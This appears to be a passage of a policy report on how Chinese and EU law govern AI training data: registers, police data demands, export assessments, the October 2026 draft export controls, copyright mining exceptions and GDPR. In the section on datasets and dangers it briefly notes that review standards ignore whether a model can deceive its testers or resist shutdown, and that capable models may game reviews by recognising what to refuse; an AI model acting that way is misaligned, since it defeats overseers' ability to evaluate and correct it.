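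Registration is voluntary, but Article 30 of *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* lets state agencies read and copy registration files if a law or regulation allows it and the files relate to a matter they are investigating or handling. The agencies must explain their purpose, may use the files only for that purpose and may not disclose them without the right holder's consent. In practice, these limits depend on whether a registration body would question a request from the police. Data offices also supervise the registration bodies and receive regular reports from them, so they can track how the register is used overall without opening an investigation.

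A lab that buys training data can easily stay out of the register. The transfer procedure applies only when the seller gives up the right it transfers. If a hospital licenses a copy of its records to a lab and keeps its own rights, the register doesn't have to change. Officials would see the hospital's entry in the register, if it had one, but not the lab's name.

Exchange records come closest to showing what a lab intends to do, since a buyer in Shenzhen has to explain how it will use the data. Hoffman reports that exchanges verify participants, log transactions and maintain an audit trail. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission write that to join, a buyer typically registers a company and names its legal representative, requirements they consider modest by Chinese standards. But these records are useful only if there is a sale, and no frontier lab is known to have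 bought a training corpus through an exchange.

The National Dataset Management Service Platform opened for a trial on 29 April 2026. A research institute built it and runs it under the NDA's guidance. Data officials use it to manage catalogues and monitor dataset construction. Suppliers use it to publish datasets and have their quality evaluated, and developers use it to search for data. If the operator logs searches, it could also learn what kinds of data a lab is missing.

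Hoffman describes the platform as intended to aggregate data from across government for training AI, but the functions she lists are closer to those of a catalogue. This fits the official aim of keeping data "physically distributed but logically centralized", where the records stay with their holders while officials manage them as one system. An official could discover that a hospital has ten million scans without being able to open any of them. An investigator could still use the catalogue to find out whom to ask for data.

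### When the police can demand data

The Data Security Law of 2021 gives the police and the state security agencies far more power than any of these records do. Article 35 sets conditions for obtaining data, although Hoffman writes that the law makes companies provide it "on demand". The agency must need the data to protect national security or investigate a crime, obtain approval through strict procedures under the relevant state rules, and act lawfully. The organisation or person holding the data then has to cooperate. Under Article 48, a company that refuses faces a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000 (about $7,400 to $74,000), and the people responsible face smaller fines.

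Because of these conditions, economic planners cannot use Article 35 merely to find out how a lab trains its models. But the conditions give companies limited protection. The article does not require a court order, specify who must approve a request or entitle anyone to be told about it. The Commission's staff also say the definition of national security keeps expanding under Xi Jinping. "On demand" overstates what the law allows, but a company that receives a request may find little difference in practice.

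The law defines data as any record of information. Article 35 therefore covers datasets, training logs and the weights of an unreleased model, even if the lab has never registered or traded anything. The data reforms may make this existing power easier to use. An agency needs some idea of what data exists before it can ask for it, and registers and sales records can provide that.

### What stays out of view

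Private purchases are the largest gap in what officials know about data, because most data in China still moves through direct agreements. Filing a model can later close part of the gap, since a lab that trained on bought data should have the contract ready for inspection. If the lab never files, the purchase may stay unknown unless an agency or a court asks about it.

A lab does not have to file a model that it uses only internally. It could train a very capable system, use it to write code or design its next model, and never submit it to the CAC. A model offered only to customers abroad would also fall outside the Interim Measures, but the export rules might apply to it.

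Ethics review may reveal some of these models. Trial measures in force since March 2026 require companies, universities and institutes that carry out AI research to set up ethics committees, according to Legal 500. A company's own committee handles most projects. Outside experts have to review three kinds:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
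- models that can mobilise public opinion or influence social values;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems in situations that put safety or health at risk.

A lab developing a new chatbot might have to show it to experts under the second item, months before filing it. An internal coding agent could fall outside all three items, however capable it was. The industry ministry began a pilot in ten provinces and municipalities only in April 2026, so it is too early to know how much the experts will see.

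Officials also have little independent knowledge of training runs. Neither the standard on training data nor the property register requires a lab to report how much computing power a run used, how long it took or which experiments failed. The lab must separate and label each batch of training data, but it keeps those labels itself. If the CAC asks about a run during a filing, it must rely largely on the lab's answer.

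Assessors test a model by asking it questions, so they don't need a copy of its weights. Anyone, including officials, can download the weights of open models, so secrecy mainly protects closed models and unreleased ones.

### Datasets and dangers

Officials could learn only a limited amount about what a model can do from even a complete list of the lab's data. Suppose two labs use the same corpus and the same 10,000 programming tasks, but one has its model attempt each task 32 times during training and the other 320 times. The second model may become much better at finding flaws in software, even though the two labs' source records would be identical.

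The CAC's review would probably miss the difference as well. The 31 risks in GB/T 45654 mainly concern what a model writes, such as subversive statements, insults or false medical advice. None concerns whether the model can break into a computer system, deceive its testers or resist being shut down. A more capable model may pass the review more easily, because it is better at recognising which questions it should refuse. The standard requires labs to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, but it treats them as a security fault rather than a sign of dangerous ability.

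Knowing which datasets a lab has can still warn officials. If a lab bought a large collection of unpublished virus experiments, they would have reason to ask what it was building. But they would need to test the model to find out whether the data had given it a dangerous skill. New legislation could bring them closer to knowing this than the data registers do. The State Council's 2026 work plan calls for faster progress on a comprehensive AI law, and Legal 500 expects regulators to write more rules on monitoring models from training to deployment.

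### The data market as a means of oversight

Hoffman sees social control as one aim of the dataset plan and argues that its rules, which cover datasets from collection to audit, put them under state management. The Commission's staff similarly conclude that the drive to commercialise data "enables strict state oversight". They argue that data becomes more accessible to the state when officials get companies to gather, standardise and circulate it.

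The system's design supports this view. The NDA oversees both the national property registration system and the dataset platform, exchanges keep logs, and state agencies have legal means of obtaining the files. The register entries that buyers use to check sellers can also help officials trace datasets.

But exchanges arrange or record only a minority of China's data trade, and large technology companies are wary of them, as the Commission's staff acknowledge. A company that worries about oversight can keep its data or sell it privately, so the records are likely to be least complete for the companies that officials most want to understand.

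Responsibility is also divided among the NDA, the CAC, the industry ministry and the police, which may limit what the state can learn by combining their information, although the agencies can still share it. Legal 500 describes the CAC as a central coordinator that often works with the police on cases involving online platforms.

Past attempts at sharing have been slow, though. Hoffman traces the aim of "logically centralized" data to 2015 and acknowledges that progress in combining social credit records has been uneven. According to the Commission's staff, 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023. Agencies will therefore probably need time to connect dataset entries with model filings.

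Hoffman and the Commission's staff therefore make a persuasive case about what officials want to be able to do, but participation in the data market is too low to show that it already gives officials a clear view of frontier labs. For now, the state probably learns more about those labs from the CAC filing, and could learn most through Article 35. This could change if the CAC's reviewers came to expect a property certificate as proof of where bought data came from. The standard already requires supporting documents from suppliers, and a certificate would be a convenient one. A lab could then find it hard to launch a model without using a register that is officially voluntary.

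## Sending training data or trained models abroad

A Chinese lab may want to train abroad because American export controls make the best AI chips hard to buy in China, while data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere rent them out. It may also want to offer the finished model to foreign customers. China regulates these steps through two systems, the CAC's review of data exports and the technology export controls led by MOFCOM. A draft from October 2026 would connect the two, because whether a model may leave the country could depend on the data it was trained on.

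### Three routes for data

A company exports data, in the CAC's terms, when it sends the data abroad or lets someone abroad read data stored in China. It makes no difference if the recipient is the company's own subsidiary. Most data can leave freely if it contains no personal information and no important data, the legal category for data whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest. For the rest, the CAC's Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows, in force since March 2024, set these thresholds:

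| What the company sends abroad | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Any important data | CAC security assessment |
| Personal information on more than 1 million people, or sensitive information on more than 10,000 | CAC security assessment |
| Personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Personal information on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of the three |

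The count restarts every January. Sensitive information includes health, finances, biometric data and anything about children under 14. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, generally need an assessment to export any amount of personal information.

For a security assessment, the lab examines the risks itself and then applies through the provincial cyberspace office. That office has five working days to check the papers, and the national CAC has seven to accept the case and 45 to decide it. The process should therefore take at most 57 working days, or just over 11 weeks, unless officials extend it. An approval lasts three years. The standard contract is quicker, because the lab and the foreign recipient sign a text written by the CAC, and the lab then files it along with an impact assessment. An accredited body handles certification, which has had its own detailed rules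 since January 2026.

The 2024 provisions also exempt some transfers. A company may send abroad the data it needs to fulfil a customer's contract, such as a hotel booking, or to manage its staff. It may also bring foreigners' data into China, process it and send it back, as long as it adds no domestic personal information or important data. Training a model on customers' data is very unlikely to count as necessary to fulfil a booking, but a lab could use the exemption for foreign data to process text that somebody else collected abroad.

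Free trade zones can loosen the rules further by publishing a negative list of the data that still needs one of the three routes. Companies in the zone can export everything else without them. Tianjin published the first such list in May 2024. Beijing followed that August with one covering five fields, including AI training data. A lab registered in Beijing's zone can therefore check its corpus against a list instead of working from the general thresholds that apply to labs outside any zone.

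### Three corpora bound for a foreign data centre

Suppose a Beijing lab has rented servers in Malaysia and wants to train a model there on public web text, the chat logs of two million Chinese users, and power station maintenance records that officials have classed as important data.

Web text is easiest to handle if the lab never brings it to China. The lab can download Common Crawl from American servers directly to Malaysia, so no data leaves China. If it filters the archive in Beijing first, it can argue that this is foreign data passing through. But the provisions don't exempt information that people have made public, and a large crawl of Chinese websites will certainly name more than a million people. Under a strict reading, the lab needs a security assessment to send its own crawl of those sites abroad, even though the Supreme People's Court's September opinions let it train on much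 of the same text in China without asking anyone.

The chat logs need a security assessment because they cover more than a million people. The lab cannot easily avoid the assessment by sending logs from fewer users. Logs from 900,000 users would be under that threshold, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. If only one user in 50 had done so, the logs would contain sensitive information on 18,000 people, and the limit for sensitive information is 10,000. The lab could try to anonymise the logs, since anonymised data no longer counts as personal information. But the law requires that nobody can identify the person or reverse the process, which is hard to achieve with free text. The lab would also have to tell users who will receive their data, and get their separate consent if it relies on consent.

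The lab needs an assessment to send even one file of the power station records abroad. The CAC reported in April 2025 that it had decided 44 applications involving important data and rejected seven. The applications covered 509 items of important data, and the CAC allowed 325 of them (64%) to be exported. It may be that none of the applications were for training a model, so they are only a rough guide to the lab's chances. Under the provisions, however, a company does not have to treat data as important for export purposes unless officials have notified it or published a classification.

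A simpler option for a lab with all three corpora is to split the training. It can pre-train on web text in Malaysia, then bring the model home and post-train it in China on the chat logs and maintenance records. Pre-training usually needs the most computing power, so the lab gets most of the benefit of the foreign chips without exporting any of the sensitive data. It runs into difficulty if it later wants to send the finished model back out of China.

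### Hard drives to Kuala Lumpur

At least one company has carried its data abroad by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March, each carrying 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video for training a model, and the engineers later took the model's parameters home.

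The amount of data is less certain. It is usually given as 80 terabytes, but retellings differ on whether this was the total, the amount per suitcase or the amount per drive. The last is implausible because no ordinary hard drive then on sale held even half that much. The other two are realistic, since each of the 60 drives would have held about 1.3 terabytes if 80 terabytes was the total, or about 5.3 if it was the amount per suitcase. A total of 80 terabytes would take about a week to send over a one-gigabit connection.

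At four bytes a token, even 80 terabytes would hold about 20 trillion tokens of text, more than the K2 Team used to pre-train its largest model. A frontier text corpus therefore fits into hand luggage, and a customs officer is unlikely to notice it. Chinese law treats a suitcase like any other means of export, so whether this company needed approval depends on what was in the files.

### The talks of summer 2026

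In 2026 officials began to consider tighter limits on data and models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the closed-door talks to June, with MOFCOM leading and the state planning agency also involved. In July the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was consulting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which summarises the report, officials were considering whether to limit transfers of AI training data abroad and whether to stop foreign users from downloading the weights of China's most advanced models, while still letting them use the models online. Companies warned that such controls could slow innovation and drive away foreign customers.

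Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, set out the dilemma that month on the Trivium China Podcast. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. But companies around the world wanted cheap models they could run themselves, and Chinese developers were almost the only ones supplying them. A permanent ban would give up the most momentum Chinese technology had ever had abroad. Schaefer guessed that Beijing would compromise by letting labs offer a new model online immediately but release its weights only after the model had passed a review.

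The October draft is less strict than that. Labs could still release weights under a licence that officials would grant more or less automatically. The draft restricts models trained on sensitive data but leaves the data itself under the CAC's existing rules.

### What the October draft would control

In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine. Fourteen would be prohibited and 26 restricted. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export technologies outside the catalogue freely after registering the contract, according to a MOFCOM statement on an earlier revision in July 2025.

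The magazine 南风窗 goes through the annex in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). Its account and MOFCOM's own examples give the main AI entries:

| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's core data | Models trained on its important data, and the core technology of models that pass a size or performance test |
| Agents | High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that pass technical tests, such as 60 working together at once |
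| Cyber security | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | None | Advanced chip design, and technology for linking and running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |

In Chinese, the first prohibition refers to 核心数据, or core data, a wording that 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) also gives. The Data Security Law already uses this term for data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, vital aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Core data ranks above important data and is managed more strictly, and very few labs can have any. English reports have described the prohibition in different ways. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) refers to "national key sensitive data", which sounds like a new and rather vague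 category.

A model can also be restricted if it used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. 南风窗 reports that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

DeepSeek is further from meeting the computing test. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters used for each token and the number of tokens. For the larger V4 model, that gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the limit. The ranking test is therefore likely to matter most for efficient developers. It is also the least clear, so a lab could finish training a model without knowing whether it will need a licence. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies,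 Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that Reuters found the rankings may concern performance, use or efficiency, but that the draft does not specify which ones count.

The public could comment on the draft catalogue until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so any part of the draft could still change.

### Online access, open weights and foreign servers

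MOFCOM's main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. In a published interview about the draft, its spokesperson applied this to the ways in which companies take models abroad:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an interface, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
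| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Exports technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Releases restricted technology as open source for the first time | Automatic licence or similar |
| Runs a restricted model in its own cloud or its own computing centre abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
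| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

So anyone who already has Kimi K3's weights can keep using and copying them. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), past open-source releases are exempt, and future ones qualify for automatic licences. MOFCOM says these licences should let a company export almost as soon as it reports.

The table doesn't cover servers rented abroad, the case many labs would look up first. The engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur used rented servers, which are neither their employer's own cloud nor a customer's. Reuters, again as relayed by EconoTimes, reported that researchers at major Chinese labs were asking whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad. To train there, a lab has to send its training code and often an unfinished model. If these contain restricted technology,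 the lab seems to be exporting it under MOFCOM's test, even if nobody at the data centre looks at it. The draft does offer automatic licences for joint research that uses overseas resources, and a lab might argue that renting servers is similar enough to qualify.

The spokesperson applied the exclusion for online access to restricted models and did not mention prohibited ones, a limit that most reports omit. A lab that trained a model on core data therefore might not be allowed to offer foreigners even a chat window.

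### Registration has already begun

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, companies have to register with MOFCOM before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement applies if they transfer ownership to someone abroad, license domestic technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control, and MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. It also covers exports that had started but not finished on 16 October. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

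The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the technology's intended use and its approximate value. MOFCOM says it wants to gauge demand for such exports and guard against risks. Officials therefore learn of a foreign licence before it takes effect, which they would not necessarily do from the CAC's model filing or the data registers. The form suits an open release less well, because the recipient is anyone with an internet connection.

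Labs have nevertheless registered open releases. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) dates this news to 22 October, six days after the announcement, and calls it an approval, though the announcement requires only registration. Both companies already had users abroad, but their registrations suggest that labs regard publishing weights as a form of licensing technology for foreign use.

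### Reasons and objections

MOFCOM presents the draft as a routine update to a catalogue it has revised several times since 2001, and says the draft targets no country. It argues mainly from safety, saying that AI that writes malicious code could help criminals or hostile groups attack power grids, armed forces and government systems, in China or elsewhere. The spokesperson added that other large economies have similar controls and that most AI technology will remain free to export.

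The safety argument explains the entries on cyber attacks well, but not why published weights are treated differently from weights supplied to one customer. Under the draft, a lab can get an automatic licence to publish a powerful restricted model for everyone, including criminals, yet needs an ordinary licence to install the same model for a single foreign hospital. If misuse were the only concern, publishing would need the stricter licence. The rules make more sense as a way to keep valuable technology under Chinese control without giving up the popularity of open models. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura reads them this way, telling Reuters that Beijing prefers to keep intellectual property and research at home while selling access abroad.

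A recent blocked takeover supports his reading. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators investigated the deal and prohibited it in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. In 南风窗's view, the case pushed officials to define in advance which technologies may not leave China. The registration rule now covers changes of ownership.

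Outside observers have been wary, though few have called the draft a ban. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who stresses that registration applies immediately, even to exports already under way, but that an export control is usually not a prohibition. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that Washington might retaliate with its own restrictions. Chinese commentators mostly approve. Ren Qing, a Beijing lawyer quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), calls the additions targeted. But two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that they were waiting for clearer instructions on how to apply the rules.

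### When training data decides whether a model may leave

Export limits on models trained on core or important data would not depend on model size. Yuyuan Tantian writes that a model whose training touches on national data security would face them however few parameters it has. A small model that predicts faults in power stations could therefore need a licence even if a much larger chatbot did not.

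The published wording sets no minimum amount of such data either. Suppose the Beijing lab adds five billion tokens of power station records to a corpus of 33 trillion. The records make up about 0.015% of the total, but the whole model would count as trained on important data. Deleting the files after training would not change this. It is also unclear how the wording applies if the lab uses this model to write synthetic exercises and trains a second model on them. The second model would not have been trained on the records themselves, although much of what it learns may come from them.

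A lab may not know that it has important data. Suppose it buys 40 industrial datasets, and each has a 2% chance that officials class it as important before the model is ready. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is classed as important is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The CAC protects companies that export data they haven't been told is important, but MOFCOM has not said whether the same protection will apply to models. Until it does, a careful lab would ask each supplier for a written statement of how the data is classed. The lab already needs good records of its sources for the CAC filing, but those records could now count against it when it applies for an export licence.

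### Industrial data and open release

The NDA is urging developers to use more of the internal records that the official dataset tiers rate as most sensitive, while MOFCOM proposes to restrict some of the models trained on those records. Labs therefore seem to have a strong reason to keep state and industrial data out of any model they plan to publish.

In the draft, however, MOFCOM offers automatic licences for open-source releases of AI technology in general and does not exclude models trained on important data. If the final catalogue keeps this, a lab could publish such a model after little more than a notification. Only training on core data would rule out publication. Most government and industrial data, such as bus timetables, published standards and ordinary repair reports, is neither core nor important, so training on it should not affect a model's export.

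The data rules may turn out to be the greater obstacle, and an automatic licence from MOFCOM would not protect a lab from the CAC. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. If a published model could reproduce the layout of a substation from the maintenance records, the lab would in effect have sent important data abroad without a security assessment. It is uncertain whether officials would see it that way, because the CAC's 2024 provisions do not mention model weights. A lab would be wise to test for such passages before release.

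These rules are still a draft, and no lab is publicly known to have left out a dataset for fear of them. Labs would most likely respond by building two models. A lab can train a general model on web text, code and synthetic data and release it openly, then let customers in China adapt copies to their own industrial records, much as Zhipu already does. General models would lose little, because labs seem to train them on hardly any state or industrial data now. Open models in fields such as energy, medicine or robotics would lose more, because scarce records matter most there and foreign users might get a version trained without them.

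## Assembling the same training data under European Union law

A lab in Paris or Munich would train on much the same web pages, code and papers as one in Beijing, but it has no national register of data rights to use and doesn't have to satisfy an agency before it launches a chatbot. European Union law works mostly through private claims. Authors can forbid copying, individuals can object to the use of their data, and the owner of a connected machine can demand the data it produces. The EU's AI Act applies to any company, including a foreign one, that offers a general-purpose model on the European market.

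### Rights in a dataset

Nobody owns data as such under EU law. The closest equivalent is the database right, which a 1996 directive gives to anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the contents. The right needs no registration, and a substantial new investment starts a new term.

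The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has narrowed the database right twice. In 2004 it held that money spent on creating data does not count toward the investment the right requires. A company that collects and checks other people's accident reports can therefore have the right, while a carmaker whose vehicles generate records as they drive may not. In 2021 the court added that a database maker must show that the extraction of its data threatens its chance of recovering its investment, which is close to the substitution test in Chinese scraping cases. Unlike China's holding right, the database right lets its owner exclude others. Only makers based in the EU can have it.

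The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets anyone who owns or rents a connected product, such as a car or a tractor, demand the data it generates. The manufacturer must give the user this data free of charge in machine-readable form, or send it to a third party the user chooses, which may have to pay a reasonable fee. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it may use the non-personal data itself.

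China's three rights set out what a party may do with data it already has, and none of them obliges anyone else to provide a copy. A Chinese factory must negotiate for the readings from its own machines, whereas a European factory can require the manufacturer to provide them. But the European factory gets only access, with no certificate to show a buyer or a bank and no claim to what the manufacturer infers from the readings.

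A landlord with 500 connected lifts could have the lifts' error codes and motor temperatures sent to the lab that wanted lift repair reports. The technicians' written reports, which would be most useful for training a language model, are probably outside the Act. The lab could use the data only for purposes agreed with the landlord, and could not use it to develop a competing lift. Manufacturers can also withhold trade secrets in exceptional cases. Companies that the EU has designated as digital gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, cannot receive data by this route. The Act is therefore more useful to a small developer of industrial models than to most frontier labs.

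### The mining exceptions

Unlike Chinese law, European copyright law has exceptions for text and data mining. A 2019 directive defines this as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works to mine them for scientific research, and authors cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for mining if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not reserved the right. For online works, the reservation should be machine-readable. Both articles also cover extraction from protected databases.

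The directive does not mention model training, but Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) finds that EU courts have consistently treated it as a form of mining. The courts disagree about how an author can opt out. In the leading case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit, for copying one of his pictures while building a dataset of images and captions for training AI. He lost in 2024, and Hamburg's higher regional court (the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) dismissed his appeal in December 2025, according to its *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025).

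The first court had relied on the research exception and thought Kneschke's opt-out from the Article 4 exception was probably valid. The appeal court applied both exceptions. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the court rejected the opt-out because a reservation in ordinary language was not machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made the copy. Kneschke appealed again, and Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* listed a hearing as expected on 3 September 2026.

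Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* compares this with two rulings that did not involve AI training. Together with the opinion that an adviser to the Court of Justice delivered in November 2026, they give a lab four answers:

| Source | What makes an opt-out valid |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court, 2024 | Automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process it |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, 2025 | A ban in a policy on a public web page can be enough |
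| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, 2025 | Ordinary language was not enough in 2021 |
| Adviser to the Court of Justice, 2026 | robots.txt works; terms of use may be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them |

The Hamburg ruling and the adviser's opinion both depend on what software can read at the time, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. A language model can now interpret a sentence such as "no use for AI training" on a page of legal terms. A lab that ignores such sentences because a 2021 crawler could not read them is taking a growing risk. The lab would also have to keep the version of each site's terms that applied when it copied the page, which would mean a large archive for a crawl of ten million domains.

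### Songs inside a model

Even where the exception covers training, it may not cover a model that has memorised a work. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics in a case brought by GEMA, the German music collecting society. On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled largely against Suno, an American AI music company, over the compositions of six songs, including "Rasputin" and "Forever Young".

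Suno had copied the songs from YouTube by getting around the site's copy protection. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports that GEMA reproduced them with four to 176 prompts per work that gave only the title, the original lyrics and the musical style. The judges concluded that two versions of the model contained the songs, and that this went beyond learning statistical patterns. They also held Suno responsible for the outputs, because such simple prompts did not determine the music.

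Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* explains that the mining exception failed because the court thinks it covers only copies needed for analysis, not the retention of whole works in a model's parameters. The distinction is sensible in principle but awkward for engineers, who do not choose which songs a model retains. A famous song appears in a training set in many versions, so a model is more likely to memorise it than an obscure one.

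Testing for memorised works also takes many attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a recognisable copy of a song on each independent attempt, 176 attempts would produce at least one copy about 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for ten attempts.

The court went further than any earlier European ruling on training abroad. Suno had trained in the United States, so the court applied American law to that copying, found that it was not fair use and ordered Suno to stop. It took jurisdiction under a German statute on collecting societies, which Bristows notes publishers and record labels could not use. Neither Munich ruling was final when Bristows wrote in August. If the rulings survive appeal, moving a training run overseas will not protect a lab from GEMA.

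### An opinion from Luxembourg

In the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, the Hungarian website operator Like Company sued under a special right for press publishers over both the training of Google's Gemini chatbot and the chatbot's summaries. The company had published a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini later summarised it for a user. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the summary included the size of a pool that the article never mentioned.

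On 3 November 2026 the court's Advocate General, an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges, called the training questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the company's articles. He also did not think training was an "online use" of the press, which is all this right covers. He added that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

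That is the most authoritative support European developers have had so far, but it has limits. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that developers must respect valid opt-outs and may not break technical protections or use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also warns that he sometimes gives "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical questions. If the judges agree that those questions are inadmissible, they may decide the case without ruling on training.

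His advice on chatbot answers is firmer. Anyone may repeat the facts in an article, but a provider can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets past a paywall, or if its answer copies the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash ruling could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals supply AI as a service and creators are no better paid. GEMA is already building a licensing market. About a week before the Suno judgment, it launched a licensed collection of around 178,000 sound files for AI developers. Copying carries the clearest legal risk for music, so a lab may well find the licence worth paying for.

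### Personal data and the Digital Omnibus

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, even if the person has posted it publicly. Labs that scrape the web can hardly get consent from everyone whose data they collect, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to meet three conditions. The lab must have a lawful interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the data for that purpose, which is doubtful if anonymised text would work as well. Its interest must also outweigh those of the people concerned, considering whether they could expect the use and how it might affect them.

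The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that developers can pass this test. Excluding risky websites, removing names and letting people object before training starts all help. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could opt out. Unlike Meta, which can notify its own users, a lab that crawls the web cannot easily notify the people whose data it collects.

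The Board said that regulators may order a developer to delete a model it trained unlawfully. By contrast, the November draft from China's data agency would generally let developers keep such a model once they have met their liabilities.

A developer needs more than a legitimate interest to process personal data about health, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects. Usually the person the data describes must have consented or clearly made the information public themselves. A crawl inevitably collects remarks about other people's illnesses, and no filter removes them all.

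The European Commission tried to address this in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) lists the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act among the laws the package would change to cut companies' costs. The Commission wanted to make explicit in the GDPR that AI development can be a legitimate interest, while giving people an unconditional right to object. It also wanted to permit sensitive data that remains after a developer has tried to remove it, and to narrow the definition of personal data.

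EU national governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) describes the position as streamlining the rules on data, privacy and cyber reporting. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments want to make AI training easier but keep the existing definition of personal data. That definition may matter more than the clause on training for a lab that buys hospital records with the names replaced by codes, because the GDPR does not apply to data outside the definition.

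Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sees the governments' position as opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, argues that most of the Commission's data provisions would undermine its own aims, because companies invest where rules are dependable. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so a lab training a model now has to follow the existing rules.

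### Intermediaries, data spaces and hospital records

The EU has tried to encourage data sharing without running the market itself. Under the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, companies that connect data holders with users must notify a national authority and stay neutral. They may not use the data for their own purposes, and they must provide the service through a separate legal entity. These rules largely prevent the conflict seen in China between exchanges and the merchants whose products they list, but they also remove one way for the companies to make money. In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed making the scheme voluntary, which suggests the scheme has attracted less trade than hoped.

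The same Act covers public records that are protected by privacy or other rights. It does not require agencies to release them, but an agency that allows reuse generally may not give one company exclusive access. The few exceptions last at most a year, whereas a Chinese city can appoint a single operator for up to five years.

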